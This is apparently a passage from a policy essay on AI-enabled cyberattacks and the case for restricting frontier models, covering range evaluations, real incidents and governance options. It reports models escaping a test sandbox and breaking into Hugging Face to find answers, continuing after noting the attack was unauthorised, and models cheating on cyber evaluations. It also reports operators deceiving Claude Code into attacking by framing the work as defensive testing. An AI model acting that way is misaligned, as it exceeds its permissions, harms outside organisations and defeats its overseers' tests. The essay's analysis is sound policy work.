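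The security company Irregular tested the same model and reached a more limited conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two companies may not disagree about the facts, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened even though some standard Windows protections were off. It regards the result as support for the Critical rating of both Astra models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

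### Model or harness

All these results are attributed to the model, but a model on its own only produces text. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the ability to attack belongs to the model and the harness together, so a government that restricts models acts on only one part of that ability.

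To show the difference, they wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They built a pipeline around it with conventional tools for spotting suspicious code, a handmade collection of test inputs and a detector that recorded crashes. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

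Without the handmade parts, the same model triggered none of the nine flaws. It identified the right line of code for two and the correct type of flaw for only one. Reporting only the score of nine out of nine would have made a very weak model seem good at hacking.

Riegler and colleagues had improved their pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. They concede this and rest their argument on the gap between the two scores. But that gap is odd evidence in a debate about AI, because the pipeline relied almost entirely on conventional tools, and the model's one credited contribution duplicated something another part of the pipeline had found. The experiment shows that a good harness can do without a good model on a small, familiar problem, but not whether it can on a large, unfamiliar one.

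They also cite a study that is more relevant to frontier models. It covers AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. With one fixed model, the success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, though this took seven days on a cluster of 192 specialised processors.

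The tests on Zero Energy, by contrast, varied the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor succeeded every time in a network that no one had tuned to suit it. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, medicine and software tasks. They gave three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI the same simple harness, prompts and budgets, and the newer models usually did better when the budget was large. Riegler and colleagues do not claim that harnesses matter more than models, because they never varied the size of their model.

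The two sets of results are compatible. A model below some level of skill cannot carry out a long attack, however long it runs, unless people build the missing skill into the harness. Above that level, a fairly simple harness is enough. Someone who loses access to Astra under a restriction therefore loses something that was hard to replace in 2026, at least for attacks on networks like Zero Energy. Nobody has shown or ruled out that a better harness would have let GPT-5.6 Sol complete the attack. AISI treats its results as a minimum that better harnesses, larger budgets or a human guide could raise.

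Riegler and colleagues expect that the attackers governments fear most, such as state-backed groups and organised criminals, will be able to build good harnesses or copy published ones. They consider restricting models necessary but not sufficient. They would also like evaluators to report the model's contribution separately from the harness's.

Scoring can also mislead. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers out of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. An AI judge counted 40 per cent of them as successes, often because it misclassified well-organised refusals as help. A single human reader found nothing usable in any of them, and three automated graders with a stricter standard also gave much lower figures than the judge, between about 2 and 12 per cent. Zero Energy avoids this problem because the password data is either right or wrong. Ranges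 can still have other problems, and in July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Security teams and many targets

None of AISI's published range results involves a competent security team. A real company may have people who notice strange behaviour, disconnect machines and change passwords during an attack. AISI's finding that a model can get through a network in 15 hours therefore applies to a network that nobody is monitoring. A company that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings might not fare much better, because the fastest run was short enough to finish overnight.

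The limited evidence on stealth is less alarming than the range results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of AI agents in realistic simulated networks, found that the agents set off decoys and left warning signs when defences were in place, and that their results varied from run to run. The study dates from June and predates Astra. Irregular's tests do cover Astra and include a separate score for evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51, while scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that models do not automatically become stealthier as their other hacking skills improve. RAND, an American research institute, recommends in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that evaluations of attack skills include active defenders.

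The other gap, which matters more for premise 2, is that each of AISI's ranges simulates a single organisation, while systemic risk concerns many at once. At $168 a run, attacking the thousand firms of the earlier example would cost about $168,000, which a successful criminal gang could afford. But that estimate assumes that the attacker already has a foothold in all thousand networks, that no firm responds, and that the model's developer neither blocks nor notices the work. It also assumes that the thousandth attack is as hard as the first. Later attacks could be harder, because the early victims would raise the alarm and other firms could patch or disconnect, or much easier, if a flaw the model found in one network existed in hundreds of others. Repeated runs against one simulated company, each starting afresh, cannot show which effect would be larger.

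AISI's ranges also end once the model controls the network. The harm then depends on what the attacker does with that control and how quickly the victims recover, as it did with NotPetya. A test of systemic harm would have to simulate the attack, along with backups, substitute suppliers and a limited number of repair crews for several connected organisations.

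## What AI has changed in real attacks

Attackers now use AI in real break-ins, and it saves them a lot of work. As of early December 2026, no such attack was known to have caused a systemic failure. The most costly well-documented case, a theft of $6.3 billion, seems to have depended very little on AI.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

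The human operators chose the targets, built software that split each attack into small tasks, and deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive testing. The model then surveyed the networks, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators approved the main steps, such as starting the break-in and choosing which data to take.

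That percentage measures effort, and the human share included the most important decisions. The bigger change was the number of attacks one person could run. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one operator could oversee 24 to 30 break-ins at once, about as many as the whole campaign attempted. The real number must have been lower, because operators had to check the model's findings, which it often exaggerated and sometimes made up.

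The known damage was information stolen from a few organisations, which Anthropic did not name. Spies usually avoid disrupting the networks they steal from, so even a much more successful campaign might not have caused systemic harm. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models. Still, the case was good early evidence that hacking skill carries over from tests to real networks. The models involved were much weaker than the ones that later solved Zero Energy.

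Anthropic has since studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI models and tools, rather than by their technical skill. The sample includes only people who got caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

### The European Commission and the Department for Work and Pensions

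On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available tool (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission did not identify the attackers or say which steps the tool had carried out. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

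Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) reports that the EU's cyber response team and the FBI warned in November about the AI tool that Politico had linked to the attack. Several groups were using the tool against organisations around the world, and according to the FBI they had been since at least August.

The British case is less clear. On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attempt to get into its systems. It took online services down as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December. Pensions and benefits were paid as normal, and the department had found no evidence of customer data loss. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* mentions 600 extra staff for the telephone helplines.

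On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" it. His office said only that day that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI assisted human hackers or ran the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the assessment for a completed forensic finding.

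So the attack was deliberate, and ministers believe AI was involved. Speed alone is weak evidence of this, because attackers used fast automated tools long before language models existed. Ministers may well have better evidence that they have not published.

Some less prominent incidents looked more like a common-mode failure. Several British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight because of hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* describes similar trouble at hundreds of French supermarkets in October and dozens of Belgian ones in early November, where retailers had to throw food away. If one flawed program caused all of these incidents, they were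 a small common-mode failure in the food supply. But nobody has confirmed a link between the French and Belgian incidents or established what caused the Belgian one, and neither outlet attributes any of the incidents to AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI models broke into a company's systems without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could build exploits, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw and searched for the answers to the test. They identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source and broke in using more unknown flaws and login details exposed online.

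OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) had earlier disclosed that they also got into four accounts on other services. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had got them.

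People did not direct the attack, but they made it possible. An OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise its cause, so they fixed the problems they knew about and restarted the tests. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible.

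OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Woodward and Rogoyski think that talk of models going rogue understates the company's responsibility. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex routes through computer systems, and the operators failed to enforce any limits. OpenAI's fuller account, published in August, weakens this view because some agents had noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, and the attack continued anyway. But both descriptions can be true, and better isolation would have prevented the break-in whichever is more accurate.

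This case provides some of the evidence that the cyber ranges could not, because the ranges had no security teams. The models faced a real company's defenders, who stopped them, but only after the models had got far into the company's systems. The effects were not systemic, but they might have been worse if someone with the same access had wanted to do harm, since many other organisations download what Hugging Face hosts.

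Restricting who may use released models would not have prevented the incident, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The incident still prompted calls for curbs on the technology, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported, and bills followed. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how models are deployed. They also cite an August BBC report in which Meta said its AI had hacked another company too.

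### PHP and Binance

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it is very widely shared. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The known use of AI was therefore defensive, at least at first.

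Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would build exploits before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days without reports of mass exploitation were only mildly reassuring, because WannaCry struck 59 days after the release of the patch for the flaw it exploited.

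In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The AI tool was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the victim's use of AI was the only new element in the attack, and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. A company that gives an AI tool access to its systems gives attackers one more thing to take over. If Segal is right, restricting access to the best models would have done little to prevent the theft.

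The loss is more than twice the IMF's 2024 figure of $2.5 billion for extreme cyber losses, but neither it nor the Cosmos Bank theft was systemic.

### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

Single cases cannot show whether attacks are becoming more common overall. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for the whole of 2025, and credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). (Many of the flaws that AI finds also remain unfixed.)

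The share of flaws that attackers exploited has held steady at 1.4 per cent, but the number has about doubled, with six weeks of the year still to go. It was under 700 in 2025, out of fewer than 50,000 flaws, and is now 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI had only helped defenders to find flaws, and attackers had carried on as before, they would have exploited about 700 again and the share would have fallen to 0.7 per cent.

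The doubling does not mean twice as many victims, because a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used on a million machines. Some attackers may also have swapped older flaws for newer ones. But the final figure for 2026 may be higher, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn. The delay before attackers exploit a flaw may also explain part of the gap between 1.4 per cent and the historical 5 or 6 per cent that Just Security gives, if the larger figure includes flaws first exploited years after they were recorded.

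Data on breaches show a similar trend. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent the year before, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon cited in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. This share could have risen because other methods became less common.

Counts of serious incidents show no surge, though they are hard to reconcile. Britain's NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week in April 2026, roughly the same as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That rate would give about 200 a year, but ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives only 80 for the year to the end of August. The two figures almost certainly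 measure different things, and both stop before the autumn, when the NCSC saw what it called "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

Investigators also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes one case where the use of AI was clear only because the attackers had left their software on a machine that Sophos could examine. AI usually leaves no trace in the victim's records, so Sophos thinks there are more AI-assisted attacks than anyone can document. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but its point about missing traces is still plausible.

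### Putting numbers on the risk

Since the records are so patchy, some researchers have tried to estimate the harm with models. In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different kind of attack. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack, such as ransomware or the disruption of infrastructure.
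2. Break each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate each factor for a world with almost no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review.
4. Pick AI test scores that might predict a change in these factors. The team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
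5. Ask experts how far each factor would move if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, and multiply them to get a range for the expected damage per year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by only a fifth, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $104 million.

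In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected damage was higher with the AI of the time than without AI. It was higher still if AI could reliably do every task in the two test sets. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, with good reason. Their method multiplies four factors, so errors compound just as small increases do. If the true value of each factor were twice the estimate, the result would be 16 times too low. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, and they disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. To produce estimates at scale, the team used language models playing the part of experts. The models' estimates of extra harm were often lower than the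 humans' and had less uncertainty. A single human expert checked the models' figures for implausible values.

Two further limits matter for the argument about restriction. The first is that expected damage per year is an average, which doesn't show whether losses happen at the same time, as in the example of the thousand firms. A model of this kind could therefore produce the same estimate for a nuisance and a systemic risk. Its ranges reflect how unsure the experts are, not how much losses vary from year to year.

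The other limit is that the method uses a world almost without AI as its baseline. A government deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know the model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. The method could in principle estimate this by comparing the results for two test scores, but it would need tests that the newest models have not already mastered, and AISI has had trouble making enough of those.

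### Two readings of the record

Sceptics conclude that AI has mostly sped up attacks on organisations that were already easy to attack. The NCSC's observations support this view. In November it said that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn's rise were new, and that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed many significant incidents on missing "fundamentals" in a speech reported by the defence think tank RUSI (*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

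ITPro adds that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because the first category would include both brand-new flaws and ten-year-old ones.

AI can also make old weaknesses more dangerous if a shortage of skilled attackers was keeping badly protected organisations safe. The NCSC similarly says that AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics.

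On the alarmed reading, disaster has not happened because safeguards have worked and attackers are still catching up with the best models. The NCSC attributed much of the autumn's activity to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This is roughly what one would expect if attackers could not easily use the frontier models directly. A week later, after AISI's results on Zero Energy, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that frontier models change the risk calculation for all organisations. The two statements are compatible because the first describes what attackers were doing and the second responds to what the newest models can do.

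The Hugging Face attack is the best single piece of evidence that alarm about AI-driven attacks is justified. It is the one well-documented case in which very capable models with reduced safeguards attacked a real company, and they found and used previously unknown flaws. But they also relied on exposed login details, a very familiar weakness.

The alarmed reading can explain any period with few serious intrusions, so testing it requires a prediction that sceptics would not make. The clearest test will come if someone publishes an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. If safeguards and lag have been holding attackers back, serious intrusions should then increase within months, even at organisations that patch promptly and protect their accounts. Sceptics would expect the increase to fall almost entirely on badly protected organisations. Defenders would get the model on the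 same day, so a year with few serious intrusions after the release could also mean that they had used it well.

Other evidence could arrive sooner. Criminal groups that have never had the skill to find unknown flaws might begin to exploit them regularly, which would count against the sceptics. AI developers could publish how often they block serious attempts on well-defended targets, and whether the same people later succeed with another model. Incident reports could record how old each exploited flaw was, whether the victim could have patched it, and how many organisations the same attackers hit in the same week. Victims can often establish those facts even when nobody can tell whether the attacker used AI.

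## Why governments might have to act rather than developers

A developer that releases a model good at hacking collects the revenue, while most of the damage from misuse falls on other people. Economists call such damage an externality, and it is the main reason for believing premise 3, that developers left to themselves will restrict their models too little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain $1 billion from releasing a model, and that the release creates a 10 per cent chance of an attack that costs outsiders $30 billion. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the release leaves the world an expected $2 billion worse off. But victims can collect no more than the developer's assets and insurance. If those total $2 billion, the developer's expected liability is only $200 million, and it still expects to make $800 million.

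The same gap affects spending on safety. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $300 million and halve the chance of the attack. It would save outsiders $1.5 billion in expected damage but save the developer only $100 million in expected liability, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not delay.

The example leaves out everyone else who gains from the release. Customers usually value a product at more than its price, and a bank that uses the model to fix its software also protects the banks it deals with. If those benefits exceeded $2 billion, release would be worth the risk, and a developer that held the model back would be too cautious. Premise 3 therefore depends on the sizes of the harms and benefits, which nobody has measured well.

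Competition makes restraint harder. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, attackers can use that one instead, so a developer that holds back alone gives up $800 million and prevents almost none of the damage. The rival can reason the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is therefore a competitor himself, warned of such a "race to the bottom". He added that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

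Outsiders also know little about models that developers have not released. Hugging Face could not have prepared for the prototype that OpenAI was testing in July. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, but an insurer or a hospital has no way to check this. Governments know things that developers do not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence and expertise in weapons and cyber defence that no private company can replicate.

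### What developers have held back voluntarily

Events in 2026 did not fit the most pessimistic version of this argument. A week after Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, OpenAI limited its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders. A source told Axios that this model was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

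Both companies went further in the autumn. OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model in September because it failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also began testing a rule that bars staff from using a new model to research its successor for 14 days, and moved more than 100 employees from improving models to making them safer, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

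Companies may have selfish reasons to adopt safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that when Anthropic races to stay ahead, it leads others to race too.

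Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that the public was depending on a company's goodwill, and that the next company to build a model like Mythos might release it widely or publish its weights. It also claims that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos. That claim looked doubtful by June, when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

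The point about goodwill has held up better, because companies disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Hadas Gold of CNN contrasts OpenAI, which opened its cyber programme to vetted bodies at every level of government, with Anthropic, which kept tighter control. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as believing that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Many people might agree with him, but those who disagree would be exposed to the risk too.

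### The September accord and the charge of capture

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of several technology companies: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities, including in cybersecurity, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports.

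The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than grading only their own.

In the example, the accord gives the board better information but doesn't change its incentives. An honest auditor might tell the directors that a release carries $3 billion of expected damage to outsiders, but the directors would still answer to shareholders who stand to gain $800 million. The companies were also already taking some of the steps, or had already promised to, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

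On 30 November Amodei published the outline of a law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside each company, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build the next one. Regulators could block models that lacked safeguards to match their abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal too weak, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI.

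David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about commercial races but notes that Anthropic is winning the current race. A rule that slowed every developer equally could preserve its lead.

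A framework Anthropic published in June partly answers Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because it would exempt start-ups until they grew large. Its rules would bind only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the exemption also leaves a gap in the protection, because a small developer could still publish a dangerous open-weight model.

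Amodei's positions on state law and liability are better evidence against the charge. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that the White House urged Congress to do roughly that in March. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, however, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and does not want compliance with the new rules to shield companies from lawsuits.

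Evaluators can have ties to the developers they assess. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, a research non-profit, receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason not to upset its client, even if nobody asks it to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

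### Objections to government control

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments can use safety restrictions to discipline companies they dislike. The June export order came after a public clash between Anthropic and the administration over military use of Claude. It also had a security reason, because Amazon had just told the White House about a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.

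This sequence does not prove retaliation. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release in the same month, which suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic was not the whole explanation. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiation. Outsiders have little other evidence of the motive. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government also kept private the rules it discussed with large developers in August, which displeased smaller developers.

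The usual reply is to put the power into a statute. Just Security proposes letting a regulator test a model before release and pause the release if the model crosses a harm threshold fixed in advance. Its example is California's threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which currently triggers only a duty to report. An official who had to show that a model met such a test would find it harder to punish a company for something else. But forecasting harm still involves judgement, so the company would need a court that could review the decision quickly.

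In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) raise a different worry, that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. They describe three bills that would give control of frontier models to different bodies: the Department of Homeland Security, private companies, or the Department of Commerce with independent auditors. Agreeing that hacking is dangerous does not settle which of them should have control, how much risk is tolerable, or whether a small hospital should get a tool that a large bank already has. Officials can answer this objection only by giving reasons for each of those choices.

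Some agencies may also want the capability for themselves. Intelligence services look for unknown flaws to use in espionage, and a service that finds one must choose whether to report it or keep it secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in 2017 that the exploit used in WannaCry had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. An agency that controlled access to frontier models would face a similar conflict, since it would benefit from a restriction that exempted its own hackers. A government could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to a civilian body, though that body would still need technical advice from the intelligence services. The sponsors of the bill favouring the Department of Commerce argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

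Whoever decides whether to restrict a model will need capable evaluators, who are scarce and can earn more working for developers. According to the Stimson Center, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. CISA's main job is defence, so the proposed cut is only indirect evidence about the government's ability to test models. Britain's AISI shows that a government can build a strong testing team, but even AISI has struggled to build tests as fast as models become able to pass them. Private evaluators could add capacity if they had proper access, but Mowshowitz doubts that they do, because developers have been reluctant to share trade secrets with the evaluators they let in.

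### Liability, insurance and safer software

A government can correct an externality without limiting who may use a model, most simply by making the developer pay for the damage. If the developer in the example could afford the full damages and were certain to be held liable, it would expect to pay $3 billion to gain $1 billion, and so would not release the model.

In practice, liability would cover only part of a systemic loss. Victims would have to show which model the attackers used, which is hard because AI leaves few traces. Under the fault-based liability that Amodei supports, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing. American and English courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A firm whose machines an attacker destroyed might have a claim, but a shop that lost two days' takings because card payments failed probably would not. Most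 victims of a systemic event could be in the shop's position.

Liability is suited to accidents that can be traced to a company able to pay, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It might also make developers more careful in general. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability, but neither thinks it is enough on its own.

Compulsory insurance would raise the amount victims could collect and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge more for weak ones. But insurers avoid losses that hit many clients at once, for the reason the example of the thousand firms shows. After NotPetya, Merck's property insurers refused a claim of about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's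 ability to function, which is close to a definition of a systemic event. A government could cover those losses, but taxpayers would then carry the risk, and developers would again have little reason to reduce it unless they paid premiums that reflected it.

Rules on software security target the flaws that attackers use. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Such rules protect against every attacker, including one with an open-weight model or no AI, and can remove a shared flaw that would have exposed a thousand firms at once. They do little about stolen passwords, old machines already in use or banks' reliance on a single payment system. They are also hard to apply to the free software that volunteers maintain and companies build on.

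All of these measures need a government to impose them, so someone can accept premise 3 and still oppose limits on access. Limiting access has the advantage of working before an attack, which matters most for losses that no court or insurer would compensate. But it also shuts out careful users along with dangerous ones, while liability and software rules let careful users keep using the models.

### Who holds the restricted model

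Restriction gives more power to whoever keeps access. The Stimson Center argues that export controls and limited releases concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) warns that the companies building frontier models become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Even voluntary limits involve choosing who benefits. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected users, one of its researchers told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

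Exclusive access to a frontier model could create security risks as well as reduce market competition. If only a government agency had GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, it could attack networks cheaply while journalists, opposition parties and foreign hospitals had no equally capable tool for finding their own weaknesses. A developer with the same exclusive access could also attack networks, or could fail to stop its models from attacking them, just as OpenAI failed to stop its models in July.

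For this reason, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases (*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute). A law that covered only releases would leave the developer's internal use and the government's use unregulated. Amodei made related proposals in June, which Saanya Ojha summarises in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. They include stronger privacy protection, limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the state.

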